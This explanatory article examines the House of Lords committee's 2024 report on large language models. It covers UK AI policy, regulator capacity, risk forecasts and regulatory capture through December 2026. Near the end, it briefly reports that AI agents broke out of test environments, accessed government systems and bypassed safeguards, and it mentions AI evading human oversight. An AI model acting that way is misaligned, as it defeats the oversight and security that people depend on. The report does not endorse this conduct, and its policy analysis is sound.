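# The House of Lords inquiry into large language models and its 2024 report

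## What did the committee investigate, and why did it say UK policy had tilted too far towards safety?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is a parliamentary report on the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The committee, which covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries, opened its inquiry in July 2023 under its Conservative chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, and published the report on 2 February 2024. It was optimistic about LLMs and broadly supported the government's approach, but concluded that ministers had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety, that large firms might shape the rules to suit themselves, and that copyright law was failing creators.

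A select committee of the Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament, can pick a subject, call for written evidence, question witnesses in public and publish recommendations, but it cannot make law or instruct a minister. The government then owes the committee a written reply, by convention within two months, and the House may debate the report on a motion that only "takes note" of it. The committee's main power is to make a department explain itself, in this case the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

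The committee had thirteen members, including the Bishop of Leeds and Lord Hall of Birkenhead, a former director-general of the BBC. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, was its specialist adviser. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, met small businesses and visited Google and UCL Business, the company that commercialises research from University College London. It looked three years ahead and treated LLMs as a contained case study of generative AI, so it did not consider laws on AI in general.

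The committee called the timing of legislation a "Goldilocks" problem. Parliament could act too early, as it did with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which made someone walk in front of the new motor vehicles waving a flag. It could also act too late, as it did with seatbelts, which were invented in 1885 but not compulsory for drivers until 1983.

The report made ten main recommendations to the government. It said the government should prepare quickly for a long period of international competition; guard against regulatory capture, where rules come to serve a few companies instead of the public; and weigh carefully the arguments for open models, whose components developers publish, and closed ones, which developers keep private. It also wanted the government to rebalance its strategy towards opportunity; boost computing power, skills and university spin-outs, and explore a "sovereign" LLM; and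 support copyright. On safety, the government should address immediate security risks; and review catastrophic ones, with mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. The last two recommendations were to give regulators the powers and staff they need, and to regulate proportionately, learning from the US, the EU and China without copying any of them.

### Ten regulators and 23 officials

The government had set out its plan in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, in March 2023. Ministers decided against creating a new AI regulator and instead asked the UK's 90 or so existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The principles had no statutory force. Critics feared that regulation would be inconsistent, so the government also promised "central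 functions", teams of officials who would assess risks across sectors, watch for new ones and help the regulators co-ordinate.

The committee supported this design and then checked whether anyone could carry it out. Stowell wrote to ten regulators on 14 September 2023, according to the list of papers in UK Parliament's *Large language models*. The committee compiled their replies as numbers of full-time equivalent staff, which varied widely.

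| Regulator | Staff on AI governance | Data scientists and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | 0 dedicated, though related work draws on 20+ | 60 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | Not given |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0 dedicated | 12, plus 20 technologists |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 |
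| Ofqual (examinations) | 0 | "A range of data experts" |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82 |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Not given | 75+, plus 3 in an AI lab |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 |

The larger staff counts slightly overstate regulators' capacity to oversee AI. Most of the 82 data scientists at the Bank, for instance, worked on monetary policy or in the Prudential Regulation Authority, and only one and a half posts there dealt with AI regulation. The shortage was clearer at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with discriminatory AI systems but had no specialists of either kind and too little money to pursue legal remedies. Several regulators also lacked the expertise to audit a model or the power to demand information from its developer.

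All of this made the central teams more important, but they had barely started work. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, a director at Ofcom told the committee he was still unclear what "shape that will take". When the committee pressed DSIT, it gave a total of 23 staff, with ten evaluating risk and thirteen working on analysis, regulatory co-ordination and delivery. The committee blamed "prioritisation choices". This is probably its firmest evidence of a tilt, because it concerns staffing rather than speeches. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 to test advanced models, had taken on 30 technical experts by April 2024.

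### The pivot of 2023

The committee based the rest of its case on a series of government announcements. In April 2023 the government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose systems that include LLMs. Its job was to speed up British capability, "ensure sovereign capabilities" and encourage the adoption of safe models. In June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety, and DSIT named Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as head of the Taskforce. On 7 July, the day the inquiry opened, DSIT announced the end of the AI Council, which had advised ministers since 2019 and was meant to promote AI's growth and use in business and society.

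The Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, which ministers said acknowledged its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". It also had a new advisory board, with members from AI research and national security. Two days later the government also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but kept the centre itself. At the start of November the government held its summit at Bletchley Park and turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Taskforce's other work, on AI in public services and on strengthening UK capabilities, stayed in DSIT's policy teams.

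Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who had sat on the AI Council, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought safety mattered, but complained that older priorities, such as skills, adoption by industry and help for disrupted sectors, were "now slipping".

Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed, arguing that the work had stayed balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. The committee acknowledged some evidence for this, listing a £400,000 challenge fund on fairness, university research programmes, AI fellowships and a scheme called BridgeAI that helps firms adopt the technology. Hogarth instead said there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that the government should deal with it before it could really start to think about opportunities. Viscount Camrose,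 the AI minister, admitted that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. He said DSIT had closed the two advisory bodies to be more agile, and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

None of these witnesses denied that attention had shifted. McLean and Camrose disputed whether the underlying work had shifted with it, and Hogarth defended the order of priorities. The committee's wording fits this evidence fairly well. The committee asked the government to "recalibrate its political rhetoric and attention", to report more prominently on its ten-year National AI Strategy, and to add ethicists and social scientists to the Institute's advisers.

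### Why safety was supposed to need industry

The committee argued that a country cannot lead on safety for long without companies and universities that build the technology. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told it that the skills people gain on commercial models are often the ones safety work needs most. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that the UK would lose influence over international standards if it failed to become a hub for developing and using LLMs. The government would also be unable to recruit the best researchers if they took better offers abroad.

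This argument rests on expert opinion. The committee offered no comparison of countries to support it, and several of the witnesses who made it spoke for industry or engineering. The Institute's record provides evidence both against the argument and for it. By November 2024 the Institute had secured access to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before their release, and it did so as a state body with no British-built LLM to bargain with. But it had hired people from leading AI companies, which is the dependence the committee described.

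The government had announced £900 million for compute, the hardware and infrastructure that AI runs on, in March 2023 and a further £500 million that November. The committee welcomed the money but doubted that the state could keep up, since Microsoft alone was putting £2.5 billion into British data centres over three years. It asked for incentives for private investment, and for fair access to public compute for researchers and small firms. It wanted to help spin-outs, the companies that academics form to sell their research, through more accelerator schemes, better licensing terms from universities and funding that lasts long enough for firms to grow in the UK. It also wanted a review of funding for doctoral students, after David Barber of University College London called the fall in funded AI places "alarming".

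The boldest idea was a sovereign LLM for government and public services. The committee considered three ways of getting one:

- buying a commercial model off the shelf, which is quick and cheap but leaves the government with little oversight of safety, bias or data privacy, and dependent on the supplier;
- building one from scratch, which gives most control but demands risky and expensive research of a sort that government does badly;
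- commissioning a developer to build a model to government standards, then running it under licence on secure government systems.

The committee preferred the third option, but recommended only that ministers explore it. The research group Epoch had told members that building and maintaining the infrastructure would cost $300–600 million, while renting enough computing power to train a model might cost $40–100 million. Even then, the members thought it was too early to use LLMs in critical infrastructure or the courts.

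### The government's reply, and the money

The government first told the media that it did "not accept" the findings, but its formal response was much warmer. Donelan (2024), then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, sent it on 17 April with a covering letter in which she answered the charge of imbalance mainly with figures. She wrote that the government had invested more than £3.5 billion in AI since 2014, including £1.5 billion in compute, and that only £100 million of the total had gone to the AI Safety Institute.

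The government's answers to the particular proposals were mixed. It had accepted every recommendation of an independent review of spin-outs and funded twelve new doctoral training centres, but conceded that inflation and higher stipends meant public money would cover fewer students. It was introducing the central functions in stages, starting with risk assessment, with formal co-ordination of regulators to follow. Regulators would share £10 million for new skills and tools. Although sovereign capability had been one of the Taskforce's founding purposes a year earlier, ministers rejected a sovereign LLM for the time being. They said the market was immature and such a model was unsuitable and perhaps not feasible "at this stage".

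In a letter of 2 May, Stowell (2024) welcomed the common ground but said that the shift towards safety had taken place between April 2023 and January 2024, and that a substantial proportion of the initiatives in the government's list predated it. Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that many of the initiatives were less than a year old, and that she hoped the committee was now assured of "a balanced strategic approach". She also thanked the members for recognising the government's focus on balance, which overstated what Stowell's letter had said.

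The dates gave both some support. The £900 million for compute came in March 2023, just before the shift. The £500 million came in November, the month of the safety summit, so ministers were not withholding money from innovation to pay for safety. The Institute had about £400 million to the end of the decade, but its budget for 2023–24 was a modest £35.5 million, of which less than £5 million (13.4 per cent) was for running costs such as salaries.

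One sum seems to have changed purpose. The £100 million of April 2023 was for a taskforce that would build capability and spread adoption. The Institute that grew out of it had £100 million for its first two financial years, and most of its spending was to go on safety research. That is a small diversion compared with £1.5 billion. On this evidence, the 2023 tilt towards safety was real in ministers' attention, the choice of advisers and how quickly teams got staff, but slight in total spending.

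Donelan's comparison also had a weakness, because most of the £1.5 billion for computing was only a promise. In August 2024, a month after the general election, the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of the plans: £800 million for an "exascale" supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers for AI research. Ministers said the previous government had never budgeted for either. The Institute, with £100 million, was already testing models.

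### From Labour's growth plan to the October 2026 funding package

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, and the inquiry closed the same day. Stowell's opening speech, in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), emphasised opportunity more than the report had. "The greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities", she said, pointing out that France had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than the UK. She said cancelling the Edinburgh supercomputer sent "the wrong message". Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after the report, wondered whether Britain was already too late to compete in frontier LLMs and would do better to build public-service tools on other people's models. He backed a sovereign LLM for that purpose. He also warned that AI could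 pose an extinction risk, so he did not fit neatly into either a "safety" or an "opportunity" camp.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, largely agreed with the committee on growth and said an AI Opportunities Action Plan would come "very soon". He objected that exascale computing differs from AI computing, a fair technical point about Edinburgh that did not address the £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Stowell accepted the distinction but still thought that cancelling big projects sends a confusing signal. According to Hansard, Vallance also promised that new clusters in Bristol and Cambridge would raise capacity thirtyfold. He said an AI Bill would place new duties on the few companies building the most advanced models and give the Institute a statutory basis.

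Over the next few months, policy moved largely in the direction the committee had wanted. The Action Plan appeared in January 2025 with 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource by 2030. In June the government revived the Edinburgh supercomputer, with up to £750 million in funding. Ball (2026) recalls in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Keir Starmer, as Prime Minister, repeatedly said he expected economic growth to depend partly on AI.

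The committee had asked for the AI Safety Institute to broaden its work and develop ways to detect and reduce societal harms. Ministers narrowed its work instead. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government was also talking far more about growth.

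Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and broke up DSIT, the department that had answered the report. He merged it with the business department and returned "digital" to the culture department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported. Ball judged that he had "scattered responsibility for technology policy across government". The committee had complained of slow co-ordination, so the change was not encouraging.

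By the autumn, attention had returned to safety. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and pressure on governments to regulate was growing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 12 October the government announced work on how to respond to serious incidents with autonomous AI agents, and said it would consider stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the Institute as keeping Britain in touch with the US and China while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

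On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced the Budget's AI spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for defence against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber programmes and an additional £120 million for the Institute, which is more than the Institute's allocation for its first two years. The Sovereign AI Fund was to receive another £60 million. It invests in promising British AI companies, whereas the Lords had in mind a model commissioned by the government. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million of the £621 million in itemised spending, or two-thirds, as security spending.

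The rebalancing lasted roughly eighteen months and then partly reversed. The October 2026 funding is not simply a return to 2023, because one package doesn't show how the whole budget is divided, and cyber defence was on the committee's own list of immediate risks. But the reasoning has changed. The committee had argued that Britain needed a thriving AI industry to lead on safety, whereas HM Treasury now argued that the economic gains would arrive only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could first withstand the threats.

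## How likely did the committee think catastrophic and existential harm was?

The committee complained about a narrow view of safety partly because it thought the worst outcomes were unlikely in the near term. It thought a catastrophe caused by LLMs was "not likely within three years", but would not rule one out. It considered existential harm, meaning a global threat to human life, almost certain not to occur within three years and highly likely not to occur within ten.

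The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee rated the severity of the harms using a five-level scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies Britain might face.

| Level | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
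| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee described its ratings as approximate and did not place existential risk on its scale. It was also inconsistent about what counts as a catastrophe. One paragraph gave the threshold as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" £10 billion in damage, but the formal finding referred to thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions of pounds in damage. A cyber attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would meet the first description but would not be covered by the formal finding.

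### The harms it expected soon

Most of the evidence suggested that LLMs would make existing crimes cheaper and easier. The committee expected four main security harms over the next three years and rated them minor to moderate, meaning at most 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds in damage.

The ratings are easiest to follow for cyber attacks and terrorism. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which would count as "limited" on the scale. The committee feared that LLMs would help attackers infect more public services and infrastructure, although Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group said the models had so far made attackers more efficient but not far more capable. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, and even the total for those eighteen years would count as "moderate". In the committee's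 worst case, propaganda or instructions written by LLMs would lead to more terrorist attacks.

The scale works much less well for child sexual abuse material and disinformation. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, said that realistic AI-generated images were already in circulation, and the committee feared that the volume could overwhelm the police. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation firm Logically, estimated that the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and said that private individuals could now produce comparable material for $1,000. In the worst case, people would still be disputing the result of a national election long after the vote. These harms are hard to measure in deaths or pounds, so "minor to moderate" probably understates the damage the committee described.

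The committee treated bias and data protection separately, as societal harms. An LLM can reproduce prejudice from its training text when it is used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing or medical diagnosis. Personal data is also hard to remove from a trained model. The committee therefore asked the Information Commissioner's Office to explain what redress people have once a developer has trained a model on their data and released it. In reply, Donelan pointed to the contract rules in existing data protection law and did not discuss redress.

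### A forecast without warning signs

The committee described three plausible routes to catastrophe. Someone might use a model to help make and release a biological or chemical agent. Models might become far more destructive tools for cyber attack, perhaps with some ability to improve themselves. A model connected to power, water or security systems might fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to work out why.

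Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said that scientists understand the warning signs of a pandemic, but that nobody had "spelled out" the equivalent for catastrophic AI risks. John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at the University of York, compared LLMs with civil aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. Engineers found the bug behind the UK's 2014 air traffic control failure in 45 minutes, and he did not think anyone could yet do that with an LLM. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that LLM developers could not do this. He wanted them to design safe systems from the start, because he thought safeguards added afterwards did not work.

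The committee called the lack of warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering routes to catastrophe and the signs to watch for. The blind spot also weakens the committee's own forecast. British intelligence analysts rate both how probable a judgement is and how much confidence the evidence allows, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The committee gave only a probability. If nobody knows what an approaching catastrophe would look like, a forecast of "not likely" deserves low confidence, and the committee should have told ministers so in the same sentence.

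Donelan replied that a new team in DSIT, the Central AI Risk Function, was running an AI Risk Register that covered immediate and catastrophic risks. Officials were making it consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment, as the committee had wanted. She did not mention warning indicators, which Stowell was still asking for when the Lords debated the report that November, according to Hansard.

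### Was existential risk "exaggerated"?

The witnesses disagreed more about existential risk. In the committee's basic scenario, people gradually hand over control to systems they do not understand, or a system pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the LLM company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell thought LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They could not yet make and carry out the long-term plans that a machine would seemingly need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to solve that problem.

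The committee was more dismissive of existential risk in its summary than in the full chapter. In the summary, it called concerns about this risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers. In the chapter, it described the threat as highly disputed, found no consensus on the long-term likelihood, acknowledged a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" and said the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

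The chapter's wording causes a further problem, because "remote chance", "highly likely" and "almost certain" are all terms from the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed a yardstick of this kind in the early 2000s, so it was well established by the time of the inquiry. In the version the government published in 2025, "remote chance" means up to about 5 per cent, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent and "almost certain" means about 95 per cent or more.

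If the committee was using the words in this sense, it put the chance of existential harm at up to 5 per cent within three years and roughly 10 to 20 per cent within ten. The ten-year figure is too high for a "remote chance", and nobody who believed it would call the concern exaggerated. The committee did not cite the yardstick, so it may have been using the words in their ordinary sense. It may also have meant "remote chance" to cover only the three years, but that would leave its ten-year estimate unclear, and a 1 per cent chance would justify a very different policy from a 15 per cent chance.

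Under guidance on the National Security Risk Assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, government planners set aside scenarios that have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years or are too small to challenge central government. A 1 in 1,000 chance of existential harm would be a hundred times that cut-off. The committee took its impact scale from the same system, but said it was not attempting the full assessment, in which officials plot impact against likelihood.

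An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why the combination matters. Suppose that over ten years there is a 90 per cent chance of an LLM-assisted attack that kills 100 people, and a 2 per cent chance of one that kills 10,000. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

- likely attack: 0.90 × 100 = 90 deaths
- unlikely attack: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 deaths

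Ranking by likelihood puts the smaller attack far ahead, although the larger one has more than twice the expected loss. With human extinction, the difference in expected loss would be enormous even at tiny probabilities. But the result would then depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure, which is a reason to be wary of comparing expected losses.

The committee's best defence is that ministers have limited time and staff, so they should consider how much harm each effort would prevent. Suppose £10 million would halve the risk of the likely attack, saving an average of 45 lives. If the same money would cut the risk of the unlikely attack by only a tenth, because nobody yet knows what to do about it, it would save an average of 20. In early 2024 some near-term harms were already happening, and police and security agencies had programmes they could expand. Several witnesses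 complained that talk of existential risk was distracting from this work. Stowell also told the Lords that a power struggle within the industry had influenced the debate.

This is a good argument for dealing with near-term harms first, but a weaker one for putting off the others, because legislation is slow. Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, told the committee that the EU had started work on its AI law in 2019 and that it would not take effect until around 2025. At that pace, a government that wants rules in place for a danger ten years away would need to start within about four years.

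Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a similar complaint in the 2024 debate, according to Hansard. He pointed out that the committee had given existential risk seven paragraphs out of 259, and had written that it hoped concerns would decline as understanding grew. "I am not happy to rely on hope", he said. He thought even a very unlikely disaster justified precautions, and quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared such precautions to fire insurance. Stowell answered that the committee had taken risk seriously.

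### What it wanted in law

The committee's recommendations were tougher than its forecasts of harm would suggest. It said it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary agreements with AI companies in the long term. The turmoil over OpenAI's leadership in late 2023 had shown that the people who make such agreements can change suddenly, and Britain had no safety-testing agreements with Chinese firms.

The committee therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would share the results with the government, which could enforce safety recommendations and suspend a model's release. If a model posed a credible threat to public safety, the government could order a recall or tell websites to take it down. The committee didn't say exactly which models should qualify. It thought capability was probably the best guide to a model's danger, but also the hardest to measure,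 and suggested combining it with other measures such as size, computing power and cost.

Recalling a model is of little use once its developer has published the parameters for anyone to copy and alter. Google DeepMind told the committee that users can then get round any safeguards, and that the spread of dangerous capabilities is irreversible. People could already train some open access models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. The committee saw a credible security risk in open access models, but thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. It asked the Institute to find ways of tracking models after release, set common expectations for documentation and review whether developers could safely publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. It thought closed models might be insecure too, since hackers, spies or disgruntled employees could leak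 them.

The committee did not recommend a broad law on LLMs because it considered the technology too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. It supported international co-operation, but expected this to be slow and said it "must not delay domestic action".

Donelan accepted much of this in principle. She agreed that a law aimed solely at LLMs would be premature and that ministers should not wait for international consensus. She also agreed that "some binding measures will ultimately be required", but only once the government understood the risks better, and she did not commit to the testing or recall powers. Early findings on legal liability were that businesses using AI could be responsible for risks that began when the developer trained the model, and that existing law made it hard to hold the developer to account. Donelan promised an update on developers' responsibilities by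 the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost office that July.

Labour's promised AI Bill was meant to make some rules binding. But in the November 2024 debate, Lord Vallance responded to a question about mandatory testing by saying the voluntary model was "the correct one" (Hansard). In June 2026, a speaker in another Lords debate complained that waiting had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

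That was still a fair description in December 2026. General laws on data protection, equality and online safety apply to AI, but Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps. These include the lack of statutory access to models, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. MPs also found too few safeguards for "irreversible release", the problem the Lords had raised about open access models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill for access to the models.

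Ministers have begun to consider narrower rules. In October the Cabinet Office floated changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could protect essential services such as hospitals from AI systems that evade human oversight, and could cover the reporting of near misses. On 30 November Andy Burnham said humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. The Lords had recommended the opposite order, and Donelan had agreed with them.

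### The forecasts after nearly three years

The committee's three-year forecast runs to February 2027. It will probably prove correct, since by early December 2026 no LLM had caused a catastrophe in Britain on the scale the committee described. That is weak evidence that the forecast was good, because a catastrophe would probably not have happened even if the true chance had been 30 per cent, and changes in the technology are a better test.

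The committee was least accurate about which kind of security problem would come first. It expected the most immediate concerns to come from familiar crimes made easier, "rather than qualitatively new risks". Some of that has happened. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the head of MI5 had described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance and attacks. But it also reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents were a new kind of problem, though far from catastrophic. The Lords committee had listed loss of control among its general threats, but discussed it mainly as a distant existential risk.

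Russell's evidence about planning is also out of date. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks require far less planning than overcoming human resistance would, but the inability to plan was one of the chapter's more concrete reasons for reassurance, and that reason is now much weaker.

The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company described the step in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) as precautionary and provisional. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant risk threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out.

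*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports the committee's view that an attacker would still need some expertise and probably sophisticated facilities. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

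McLean's point about warning signs still applies. The first gap on the MPs' list is that Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or where the risk thresholds lie, so the government has no settled way to tell when a model has become too dangerous to release. The MPs also concluded that the most capable models are advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks.

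## How did the committee think large companies could shape AI rules in their favour?

The committee wanted binding safety tests but worried about who would help write them. It called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and recommended safeguards against "inadvertent" capture, because capture can happen without anyone being corrupt. The process it described has four steps.

1. **Officials lack expertise.** Ian Hogarth gave evidence eleven weeks after taking over the Taskforce, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said he had found "one lone researcher" with a background in machine learning at DSIT. People with the right skills could earn ten times as much in industry.
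2. **They turn to a few companies.** These companies provide staff, advice and access to models. In April 2024 the AI Safety Institute still could not test new models extensively before release, despite the companies' promises, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*.
3. **They come to share the companies' view of the risks.** Critics told the committee that catastrophic risk was dominating the debate, often at the urging of people who had built the models, and was distracting from copyright, bias and reliability.
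4. **They write rules that only those companies can afford to meet.** Small competitors then leave the market or never enter it.

The last step depends on fixed costs. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British developer of open models, told the committee that GPT-4 cost about $100 million to develop. Suppose, for illustration, that a compulsory safety assessment cost $1 million. That would add 1 per cent to OpenAI's cost of developing GPT-4, but a start-up that had spent $50,000 adapting someone else's model would pay twenty times its development budget for the assessment.

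Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a former member of the AI Council, disputed the claim that government lacked expertise. He felt "a little annoyed" to hear it, because he had been working with government for seven years and public money was already supporting AI research groups. If he was right, officials depended on companies partly because they had not consulted universities.

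### Open against closed

Safety rules could also determine whether open access or closed models succeed commercially. Closed developers make money by charging for access. Hogarth described a "rich get richer" effect, in which the best model attracts customers and capital that fund the next one.

Open developers have commercial motives too. Hogarth compared Meta's release of its Llama models to Google's use of Android to catch up with the iPhone. A company can give away one layer of a technology to weaken a competitor while making money from another.

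Smaller firms can benefit from open models. Brooks said Stability AI had adapted Llama 2 within days of its release, and that people had downloaded the adapted version about 300,000 times in a month. He added that a business or public body can run an open model itself, without handing its data to a company overseas.

Strict rules on publishing models would protect closed developers from competition from freely available models, while an exemption would favour open developers. Most witnesses wanted rules that suited them. One was OpenUK, a trade body for open technology, which submitted *written evidence (LLM0115)* (2024).

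| Witness | Argument | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft | Powerful open LLMs need more guardrails, though open technology is good in general | Google develops closed models; Microsoft backs OpenAI |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Large AI firms must not become a "government-protected cartel" through "speculative claims of AI risk" | Venture capital firm that invests in start-ups |
| Stability AI | Government should make open innovation and competition an explicit objective | Releases open models |
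| OpenUK | "Open" covers many technologies, as "vehicle" covers cars and lorries, so rules must be nuanced | Represents open technology businesses |
| Getty Images | Open models should not slip through "gaps in the fabric of regulations" | Owns images that developers want for training |
| Open Markets Institute | Dominant firms may distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks" | Campaigns against monopolies |
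| Neil Lawrence | There is "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" | Academic, in a chair named after DeepMind |

The committee backed neither open nor closed models, because it thought closed ones carried risks of over-reliance and concentrated power, and powerful open ones carried security risks. Its economic reason was the mix of AI companies in Britain. Of roughly 3,170, 88 per cent were small or very small, and many could experiment cheaply with open models, while a few firms such as Google DeepMind competed at the frontier. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee he would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could stay as they were, but he feared what the next generation would offer criminals.

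### How good was the evidence?

The committee acknowledged that witnesses' interests had shaped their arguments. That is a reason to discount what they said, but a self-interested argument can still be correct. Google and Microsoft stood to gain from guardrails on open models, yet the committee accepted that nobody can reliably recall a model once it is published. Brooks stood to gain from competition policy, but he was fair in saying that twenty years of the digital economy had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Lawrence is probably the most persuasive witness on regulatory capture because he had no model to sell and took the security concerns seriously.

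The committee did not identify a British AI rule that companies had shaped in their favour, and in early 2024 there were hardly any binding rules. Its most concrete evidence was a press report that large technology firms were funding the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI policy in Washington. It also pointed to two rival industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum (led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic) and the AI Alliance (backed by Meta and IBM). This is good evidence that companies were seeking influence, and the government did depend on their expertise, but neither amounts to regulatory capture.

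Large companies do not always welcome safety rules. According to Hansard, Stowell told the Lords in November 2024 that members had visited San Francisco and heard concerns from "big tech to small start-ups" about California's attempt to legislate on frontier models. If safety law were mainly a way to keep competitors out, the biggest firms should have been keener on it.

The committee's own mandatory tests could have created the barrier to competition it feared. To avoid this, it proposed testing only "high-risk high-impact" models, measuring how new standards affect competition and sparing low-risk open access providers. Stowell asked ministers to promise that tests would apply only to "the largest and riskiest models", because a lower threshold would cover too many businesses.

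Such a threshold would protect the start-up in the earlier example. It would do less for the most advanced open-access models, because even a developer as large as Meta could not comply with the recall orders the committee wanted. The committee did not fully resolve this conflict between its safety and competition policies.

Labour's promised AI Bill would have followed Stowell's approach. In October 2024 the minister Feryal Clark said its requirements were for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). By January 2026 the government held that the "vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*). This benefits developers because it puts much of the burden on the businesses and public bodies that use their models.

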